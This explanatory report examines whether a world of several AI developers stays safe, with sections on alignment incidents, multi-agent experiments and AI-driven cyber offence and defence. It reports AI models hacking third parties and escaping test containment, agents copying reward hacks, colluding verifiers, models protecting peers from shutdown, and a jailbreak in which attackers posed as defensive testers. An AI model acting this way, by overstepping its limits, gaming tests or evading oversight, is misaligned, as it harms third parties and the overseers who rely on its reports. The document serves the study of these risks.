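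Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) reports unsanctioned behaviour in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and calls the conduct in the worst case "a severe form of dishonesty".

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some runs also contained an error that made the task look impossible within its proper scope. AISI accepts that its design contributed, but notes that the model sometimes went beyond that scope even when it could have finished the task as intended.

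A misunderstanding about what was real doesn't fully explain the behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, if asked separately, that the attack would harm real people. It also attacked in 3 of 25 trials in which its notes explicitly told it not to. Six of the seven models in the experiment, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, frequently showed the same gap between what they said and what they did.

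In a different incident that month, several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were taking an internal test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards. They escaped an environment OpenAI had believed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI has since deactivated the prototype.

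Woodward and Rogoyski regard this as a failure of containment. In their view, OpenAI told the models to find complex routes through computer systems and they did so, while the company enforced no boundaries and did not isolate the test properly. If they are right, that is fairly good news for weaker developers, because any organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model. OpenAI's technical report adds that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident. But containment is a poor substitute for alignment if the AI is better at finding holes than its developer is at closing them. Anthropic says its own incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments, but still holds that a model should behave well when other protections fail.

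Anthropic's incidents also show how hard it is for a developer to know whether it has spent enough on alignment. In September it described four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems during tests that a partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. In July it had called the first three cases closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it also blamed the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. Models' reasoning is also becoming harder to oversee.

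Newer models do not always behave better. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra overstepped more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

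The two richest independent laboratories have therefore not achieved reliable operator alignment, at least for long and difficult tasks. They may have spent too little on it, so this doesn't show that alignment is unaffordable. The 24-hour review was about a ninetieth as long as Kokotajlo's three months, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. What companies spend today is a lower limit on the tax, and nobody has yet shown how much more is needed.

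### Weaker developers

There is much less evidence about other developers. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated a plan for managing the risks of frontier models in 2025. Most such measures were voluntary.

In November 2026, the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI published the most detailed plan from an open-weight laboratory, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It recommends stricter limits before release than a closed developer would need, because release can't be undone. It leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, but adopts warning lines for it from a companion document. This is a reasonable way to compare open models with closed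 ones, but it doesn't settle whether Z.AI can align its own models, and a framework can't show how those models behave.

Kimi K3 is one of the few open-weight models with a published government assessment. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a joint British and American test in July, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The test can't show that Moonshot is behind Anthropic or OpenAI, because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. It also examined whether a model would obey a harmful request, whereas the incidents at the leading laboratories involved actions that nobody had requested.

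If a developer reported no incidents, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred. Anthropic missed its fourth incident in its first search, and a laboratory without the staff or computing power for such a search would not find its own. The inequality gives a reason to expect weaker developers to do worse, because they have no lead to give up for alignment work and the same expertise costs them a larger share of their budget. But they may be able to copy much of what the leaders learn, and the present evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

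### After the weights are public

A developer of open weights must also consider how long its safeguards will last once other people can retrain the model. Current methods resist retraining poorly. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences against harmful retraining on four open-weight models. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, and in one set of runs the defended models ended almost as harmful as the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one of the models, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable.

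According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) suggests that keeping the knowledge out of the training data, which had looked more promising, may add little or no resistance.

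*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness when the developer lets customers retrain them, as most commercial developers do. Unlike a publisher of open weights, however, the developer of a closed model can still refuse a customer or end the service.

These studies mostly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. A model that has lost its refusals may obey its new operator better than before, so the results are better evidence of the burden that open models place on defence than of operator alignment. But Tse and colleagues note that ordinary, well-meant retraining can also weaken a model's safety training, and that a repair reaches only users who choose to install it. Anyone who adapts an open model therefore has to repeat some of the alignment work. A hospital that retrained one on its own records would need to check whether the model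 still stayed within its limits, and few hospitals employ anyone who could do that.

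## Whether a mix of aligned and misaligned AI systems stays safe

Some developers will probably fail to align their systems. How many must succeed to prevent a catastrophe depends on how much harm one misaligned system can do when the others work as intended. If it can cause a catastrophe by itself, every developer has to succeed. If the aligned systems can stop it together, a majority may be enough. If one aligned system can provide defences for everybody, only one developer has to succeed.

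Suppose that five developers each try to align a powerful system, and that their chances are independent:

| Chance that each succeeds | All five succeed | At least three succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.99 | Over 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | Under 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

If safety requires all five developers to succeed, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance, there is still a 41 per cent chance that at least one fails. If one success is enough, five developers with only a 10 per cent chance each have a 41 per cent chance of producing at least one.

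If the developers succeed or fail together, five developers are no different from one, so every entry in the top row becomes 0.9 and every entry in the bottom row becomes 0.1. Correlation therefore raises the chance of safety if every system must be aligned, and lowers it if only one must be.

Misaligned systems can still cause a catastrophe when another system is aligned. If one of five systems is aligned, and each of the other four has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe despite the defences against it, the overall chance of catastrophe is 34 per cent. If a thousand people ran misaligned systems, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance would be 63 per cent. Better defences reduce the number of developers who have to succeed at alignment.

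### When one system in ten is aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that several AI powers would be safer than one. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. Humanity then has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome if a single AGI defeats all the others, but if a large population of AGIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people could survive with a "critical mass" of such advocates, or by joining coalitions, as small states do. They concede that people might die as bystanders in wars between AGIs, and that a single AGI could be safer if such wars were likely enough.

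The argument relies on the law of large numbers, but only a handful of developers are near the frontier. If each of five independent developers has a 10 per cent chance of building an aligned system, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of them does. It would take 44 developers to bring that chance below 1 per cent.

Let *s* be humanity's chance of surviving when at least one of the five systems is aligned, and assume that humanity does not survive when none is. The overall chance of survival is then 0.41 × *s*, which is higher than the single winner's 10 per cent if *s* is above 0.24. If *s* is a half, five developers give humanity a 20 per cent chance. The thought experiment does not show how large *s* is, which depends on whether a few friendly systems can protect people from a hostile majority.

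Holden Karnofsky's hopes rest on aligned systems greatly outnumbering misaligned ones, which could happen if systems of roughly human ability turn out to be easy to align. People could then extend this advantage by having the aligned systems do alignment research, demonstrate dangers, monitor other developers and repair security holes. He grants that a heavily outnumbered group of misaligned systems could still cause a catastrophe, but he does not think anyone should assume the worst from such a favourable starting point.

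Having more aligned systems than misaligned ones helps only if the systems are of similar strength. Suppose nine aligned systems jointly oppose one misaligned system, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its total strength. If all ten are equally strong, the aligned side wins 90 per cent of the time. If the misaligned system is 64 times as strong as each of the others, which is the gap a six-month lead would produce if strength doubled every month, the aligned side wins only 12 per cent of the time. This is why Kokotajlo cares most about whether the strongest systems are aligned.

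### Whether misaligned systems would join forces

Misaligned systems with different goals might obstruct one another, and people could try to exploit that. Lukas Finnveden, in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, thought this unlikely to work if every superintelligence were misaligned. He expected them to be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains.

Another commenter, GideonF, replied that one of the misaligned systems might do better by siding with people. If there were three, an equal split would give each a third of the future's resources. Humanity could instead offer one of them 80 per cent for help in defeating the other two. If both plans were equally likely to succeed, that system should accept as long as it thought humanity had more than a 42 per cent chance of keeping its word.

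Thane Ruthenis objected that people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal, so the superintelligence would betray them once it no longer needed them. If they asked it for tools to check its honesty, it would build the tools to mislead them. Even if it gave them a mathematical proof, it might exploit an error in the software that checks proofs, or in how people understand the result. Finnveden agreed that the outcome was uncertain, but doubted that humanity would credibly offer a large share of all future resources.

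Ruthenis's objection is strong for systems far beyond human ability but weaker for the first roughly human-level systems, because people would still control their hardware and could observe much of what they did. A smaller payment might also be enough if the systems were averse to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, proposes training systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such a system would take a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to be misaligned, it might prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky rebellion. This would answer Finnveden's doubt about the size of the offer, but only if developers managed to instil risk aversion in a system whose other goals they had got wrong.

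Some experiments suggest that separately built AI systems can come to cooperate against their instructions. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that were supposed to verify each other's work but were rewarded for accepting it. Pairs that had begun to approve unverified work kept doing so after learning that the reward had stopped. While the reward lasted, the habit re-formed when a different model replaced one of the pair. It ended when Cahyono wiped the agents' memories or repaired the fault that had made honest checking impossible. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight models from American and Chinese developers acted to protect another model from being shut down, without being asked. These results count against relying on rivalry between systems as a safeguard, though they don't show systems planning to divide the world.

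### Whether alignment failures are independent

Abram Demski raised a different problem in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. Even if there were hundreds of leading AI companies, they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. One company's model can also pick up the behaviour of another company's model from text that model wrote. A flaw in the shared method could therefore make every system misaligned at once.

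Nobody has measured how strongly alignment failures are correlated across AI systems, but researchers have measured the correlation for ordinary mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing would produce 33 per cent. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes.

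Such figures depend on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Many models will get hard questions wrong whether or not they resemble one another. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically with the baseline and the set of models.

Suppose that with probability *c* all five developers succeed or fail at alignment together, and that otherwise their chances are independent. The correlation between any two of them is then *c*. If each has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent under full independence, but 17 per cent when *c* is 0.78, the middle of the forecasting range. If humanity survives half the time when only some systems are aligned, and always when all are, its overall chance of survival falls from about 20 per cent to 12 per cent, slightly above the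 10 per cent it would have with a single winner.

Alignment failures may be less correlated than factual mistakes, because companies train their models' conduct differently. The simulations by UK AISI and Anthropic give mixed evidence on this. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI often overstepped, but newer models did so less at Anthropic and more at OpenAI.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. If a thousand hospitals ran copies of Kimi K3, the chance that at least one of them had a well-aligned model would be roughly the same as if only one hospital ran it.

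Similar systems can also make the same mistake at the same time without communicating. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 GPT agents a choice of two roads and a tip about which to take. When the researchers added a warning that others might follow the tip, nearly all the agents took the same road. The average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Two other model families shifted in the same direction, but their agents did not all settle on one road. Defenders with similar systems could likewise all guard against one attack and leave the same gap open to another.

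### What one aligned laboratory is worth

Tom Davidson thought Buterin's arguments should make people much happier about a world in which only one lab solves alignment. He saw this as a reason to oppose merging every project into one. If one lab's aligned system can build defences against the others, merging the projects would leave fewer chances of success.

The strength of this argument depends on how correlated the developers' results are. In the examples above, five developers gave humanity a 20 per cent chance if their results were independent and a 12 per cent chance if they were strongly correlated. A merged project would therefore have to raise its own chance of success from 10 per cent to between 12 and 20 per cent to be equally safe. It might do so, because it would have more time and more specialists and would not have to race its former rivals. The case for keeping laboratories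 separate is much stronger if they use different methods.

The aligned laboratory must also still be in business when its help is needed. Kokotajlo, who expects power to consolidate, suggests that misaligned superintelligences could use politics to arrange a merger, or drive other companies out of business with better products. They could then quietly neglect any defences that threatened their plans.

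Davidson thought people might notice such neglect. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Kokotajlo replied that staff would disagree about whether an omission was sinister or a different judgement, as outsiders disagree about AI companies' conduct today. Davidson accepted that the company probably would not make this much effort. An aligned AI of similar ability at a rival laboratory would provide a better comparison than human experts, because it might propose defences that no person would think of.

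### How agents behave in groups

Experiments published in autumn 2026 suggest that a model that behaves well alone can behave badly in a group. The arithmetic so far doesn't account for this, because it assumes each system's alignment is fixed.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code for programming tasks in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. They were told not to cheat the tests and that they could report the problem instead. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling team members that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

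Cheating then spread by example. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Catching the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them afterwards still cheated. An honest agent's warning worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had already accepted.

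In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later, or to 12 per cent if the honest agents posted warnings. But when the same networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

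Copying also depended on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every OpenAI model that Vaid tested copied accepted cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is evidence that failures are not perfectly correlated across developers' models, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

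Groups can also become less safe without any bad example. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a manager who divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With two older models, the gap was 5 points or less.

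The main cause was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, so they were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed sick patients or fix the problem. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who had authority to change any part of the program. The gaps were smaller on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well.

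All these agents had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each agent a different user and made the agents share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared these teams with a single agent that served every user, across 77 scenarios. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, even though they could message one another. A single Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share that did anything fell from 66 per cent to 10 per cent.

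GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because an agent was setting priorities.

### From teams of agents to rival powers

These experiments differ greatly from a world of rival superintelligences. Most of the groups were copies of one model working on short tasks, and none of the agents was trying to gain power. Rival states would not let their systems share a record of accepted work, so cheating should spread less easily between those systems than it did in Vaid's teams. The states would also have more reason to check on one another.

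Hostile systems inside a group need not take it over permanently. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) tested groups of twelve agents that had to dismiss or escalate an ambiguous security alert, and replaced some of them with hostile agents that always dismissed it. The honest agents' average chance of dismissing the alert was 61 per cent with two hostile agents and 68 per cent with five. It returned close to its original level once the researchers replaced the hostile agents. But the model was small, and its instructions rewarded agents for matching their partners. Superintelligent saboteurs would also try to prevent their removal.

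Diffusion of responsibility seems more likely to carry over. Rival powers would each look after their own security, and no one would have the job of checking that the world as a whole was safe. Appointing a lead with authority over everyone would solve this, but a distributed exit rules that out. Paliskara and colleagues also note that a lead will not always be available when agents belonging to many different people interact.

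Common procedures sometimes worked without one. In one of their environments, agents often placed a group order before reading messages from the others. When the researchers reran failed cases with Claude Opus 5, 46 per cent succeeded without any change, and 73 per cent succeeded when the software blocked each order until the agent had read its messages. At the clinic, giving every agent clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 per cent to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84 per cent. Rival powers might agree to report incidents or warn one another before risky actions, although the agents in the experiments could not refuse the rules.

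Testing models one at a time is also a poor guide to how they behave in groups. Of the five models Srinivasan and colleagues tested, Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single-agent results on the sepsis task but the smallest on the news task. A developer that tests its system only in isolation could count it as aligned and still be surprised by how it behaves with other agents.

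## Defence against cyberattack

Secure computers limit the harm that misaligned AI systems and malicious people can do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expected attackers to have the advantage until defenders could afford to find nearly every flaw. AI is now making the search much cheaper for both sides, so a distributed exit depends partly on what happens when attack and defence both improve.

### When both sides search harder

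Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model this by counting zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system contains N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random while the defender finds and fixes D. The attacker then expects to hold

A × (N − D) / N

zero-days. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds any given one with probability *p*, this becomes 100*p*(1 − *p*). The last column of the table adds a complication, which is that organisations never install 30 per cent of the fixes.

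| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if everyone installs every fix | Usable flaws if 30% of fixes are never installed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 33 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 30 |

Consider a simplified illustration, not an estimate for any real system, in which an attacker and a defender search for the same set of flaws. When both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort by both mostly helps the attacker. Once each finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

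The attacker's workload follows the same pattern. An attacker must find two flaws to expect one zero-day if the defender has fixed 50 of the 100, but must find all 100 if the defender has fixed 99. The last few fixes therefore add far more to the attacker's work than the first few.

Greater spending helps defenders in only some kinds of conflict. If a defender fires ten interceptors at ten missiles and stops 90 per cent of them, one missile gets through. With a hundred of each, ten get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever deploy enough interceptors to block every path. Software is more promising because a program has a finite number of flaws, and fixing one stops every attack that relies on it.

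The model assumes that the developer and the attacker search for flaws independently. If they tend to find the same flaws, with a correlation of 0.6, the attacker has 10 zero-days at *p* = 0.5 instead of 25. AI could create such a correlation, since a developer and an attacker who use similar models may find similar flaws. Similarity between AI systems would then help defenders, although it also makes alignment failures more dangerous.

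The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated searching would decisively favour defence in the long run if defenders found a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. They consider the short-run effect ambiguous. AI also speeds up coding, and Woodward and Rogoyski worry about people with little programming expertise using AI to write software and then bringing it into company systems.

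The more immediate problem is that available fixes haven't been installed. Defenders have already found and written fixes for nearly all of the 30 usable flaws in the table's bottom row, so a better search can't remove them. Real attackers may do even better, because they can use a published fix to locate the flaw.

### Why defenders might win in the end

Buterin believes cybersecurity will strongly favour defence in the long run. If everyone has good AI bug-finders, a developer can run them on each new version of a program and fix the flaws before releasing it. An attacker with a similar tool would then find few flaws left. Developers can also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets its specification, and isolation, which confines a program so that a flaw in it does not expose the rest of the computer. Buterin wants similar checks in the manufacture of critical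 hardware.

His evidence that software is already heading this way is thin, just a chart of falling bug rates that he got from an AI research tool. He has a better argument against people who expect superintelligence soon. If a hundred million superintelligent programmers couldn't write code without exploitable flaws, he argues, superintelligence would be much less powerful than those people imagine.

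Buterin expects some flaws to survive. People's intentions are complicated, so it can be hard to state what a program should do. Companies will also use cheaper programming to write more code, rather than safer code, wherever security isn't critical. He thinks neither problem applies to a system that keeps people alive, but attackers often reach an important system through an unimportant one, and a proof about code doesn't help when an employee gives away a password. His case therefore depends on isolating important systems as much as on finding bugs.

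He also accepts that if an attacker alone had a superintelligent bug-finder, it would uncover many flaws in the short term. Whether attackers or defenders get such tools first can therefore matter as much as how good the tools are.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, gives a reason to prefer isolation and verification to monitoring. It models an arms race between attackers and defenders who both use AI. Removing a route of attack protects against attackers of any future ability, whereas detection must improve whenever the attackers do. The parameters are illustrative, so the model indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

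Defenders have also gained from powerful search tools before. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed other programs unusual inputs until something fails. Fuzzers and similar tools have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Although attackers could download them too, they became core tools of defence. Defenders funded much of the tools' development and had deeper access to the systems being tested.

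The precedent is more reassuring about finding flaws than about exploiting them. A fuzzer typically reports a crash, and a person must then work out whether an attacker could use it, but the newest AI models can also write the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines. This time they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

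### What AI attackers can do

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed the first publicly reported cyberattack that an AI had carried out at scale and largely by itself. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that a group Anthropic linked with high confidence to the Chinese state built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent. The group falsely told the model that it was doing defensive security tests. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding flaws, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. The group targeted about thirty organisations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

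If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations, provided that nothing else limited it. Checking the agent's findings did limit the team, because the agent exaggerated some and invented others. The group's tools were mostly open-source and unsophisticated. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-run campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as missing patches, default passwords and services left open to the internet.

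Publicly available models have improved quickly at simulated attacks on a company. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that the strongest of them could complete more than half of one, whereas a year and a half earlier they had made almost no progress. A full attempt cost about £65, and no model finished. The models did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. They were also noisy enough for defenders to notice fairly easily, but Nagaraj and Lee's argument implies that this ease of detection will fade.

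By July 2026 an open-weight model could sometimes complete an attack of this sort. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to attack. They also gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and measured how far it could exploit them.

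| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| V8 flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate is 10 per cent, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Each attempt would also give a vigilant defender another chance to notice the attacker, but the simulated network was weakly defended.

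The gap in the table is real, but it overstates how much safer open models are in practice. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so a criminal who pays for access to one will usually get less help than these scores suggest. Nobody can enforce such safeguards on a private copy of Kimi K3.

Test scores may also understate what a well-funded attacker could do. AISI limits its narrower hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) because models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

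### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, citing the model's hacking ability. Under Project Glasswing, these organisations used the model to secure their software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic reported that the model had independently found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

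A company securing its software mainly needs to find flaws, and a working exploit helps it decide which are urgent, but an attacker can't do without one. Skill at writing exploits is therefore more useful to attackers than to defenders, which is a reason to restrict a model that has it, at least at first. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but they don't think it is enough when open-weight models are only months behind.

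In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a head start can help defenders greatly. If each side finds half of 100 flaws, the attacker holds 25 zero-days, but only five if defenders have had time to find 90 before the attacker finds 50. Kimi K3 did not take full control in any of the 41 browser tasks, which suggests that defenders with Mythos Preview kept a lead over users of open-weight models for at least three months.

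The benefit is limited to the software that the chosen organisations examine and to customers who install the resulting fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing "important but insufficient" and want the same kind of testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. Selective access also gives whoever chooses the recipients a good deal of power.

### More flaws than organisations can fix

Fixing flaws now seems to be more of a bottleneck than finding them. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the year's publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. That is about 315 a day. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos had found.

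Patching faster also risks shutting down an organisation's own systems. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that suggests rushed patches caused the outages that hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency in the week before they wrote. Testing each fix thoroughly reduces this risk but gives attackers more time.

The number of disclosures is an ambiguous measure of danger, because defenders know about every disclosed flaw. Counting the flaws that attackers use is more informative. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google found exploitation had grown by almost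 100 per cent. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, adds that the flaws AI discovers are more likely to let an attacker remotely run code on someone else's machine.

*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) is more reassuring. It reports that a researcher at the security company VulnCheck said in July that AI was, for now, helping people find vulnerabilities more than exploit them. This is compatible with Google's finding. If attackers exploit 1 per cent of all flaws, they exploit 500 when there are 50,000 and 1,000 when there are 100,000. The average flaw is no more dangerous, but defenders have twice as many dangerous ones to deal with and can't always tell in advance which they are.

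AI may also leave defenders less time to install each fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites 2017 research in which turning a vulnerability into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. An organisation that installed fixes within two weeks would usually have beaten an attacker who started work when the fix came out. If AI reduces the three weeks to one day, the same organisation is open to attack for thirteen days.

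Murphy and Stone are most concerned about "trailing-edge" organisations, which have little money and run old systems. These organisations often can't adopt AI defences, even though they face attackers who use AI. A small hospital can't hire a thousand people to install patches, as Bank of America can, and the maker of its older equipment may no longer issue them. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, expects organisations that have neglected basic precautions to be increasingly exposed.

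Well-resourced defenders have also had successes. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw, previously known only to attackers, in the widely used database program SQLite, and developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. The systems in a two-year American government competition that ended the following month could find and patch flaws in real open-source projects without human help. British officials now use frontier models to find vulnerabilities that would once have taken weeks or months to uncover, according to *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* (Witts, 2026).

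Some defenders hope to automate repairs too. Futurescot describes an NCSC plan in which "red" agents look for weaknesses while "blue" agents detect intruders, contain breaches and fix problems automatically. This could shorten the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. The November outages suggest that such agents would need to be very reliable before anyone let them change hospital or airport systems unsupervised.

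### Weaknesses in encryption

In early December 2026, the problem spread from programs to the mathematics that protects them. On 30 November, Anthropic had published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind new encryption standards that should withstand quantum computers. An internal version of Claude had found the results. One paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack the standards, but the other three support their security. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack has no practical use because it would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

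Two days later, American security agencies announced that several AI companies had told them of more worrying findings, which affect some cryptography already in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*). The agencies did not consider this an immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

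OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in cryptography while testing unreleased models. The new quantum-resistant standards are unaffected. Both companies are keeping their methods secret and will switch their own systems to these standards by mid-2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). They had previously planned to switch several years from now (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

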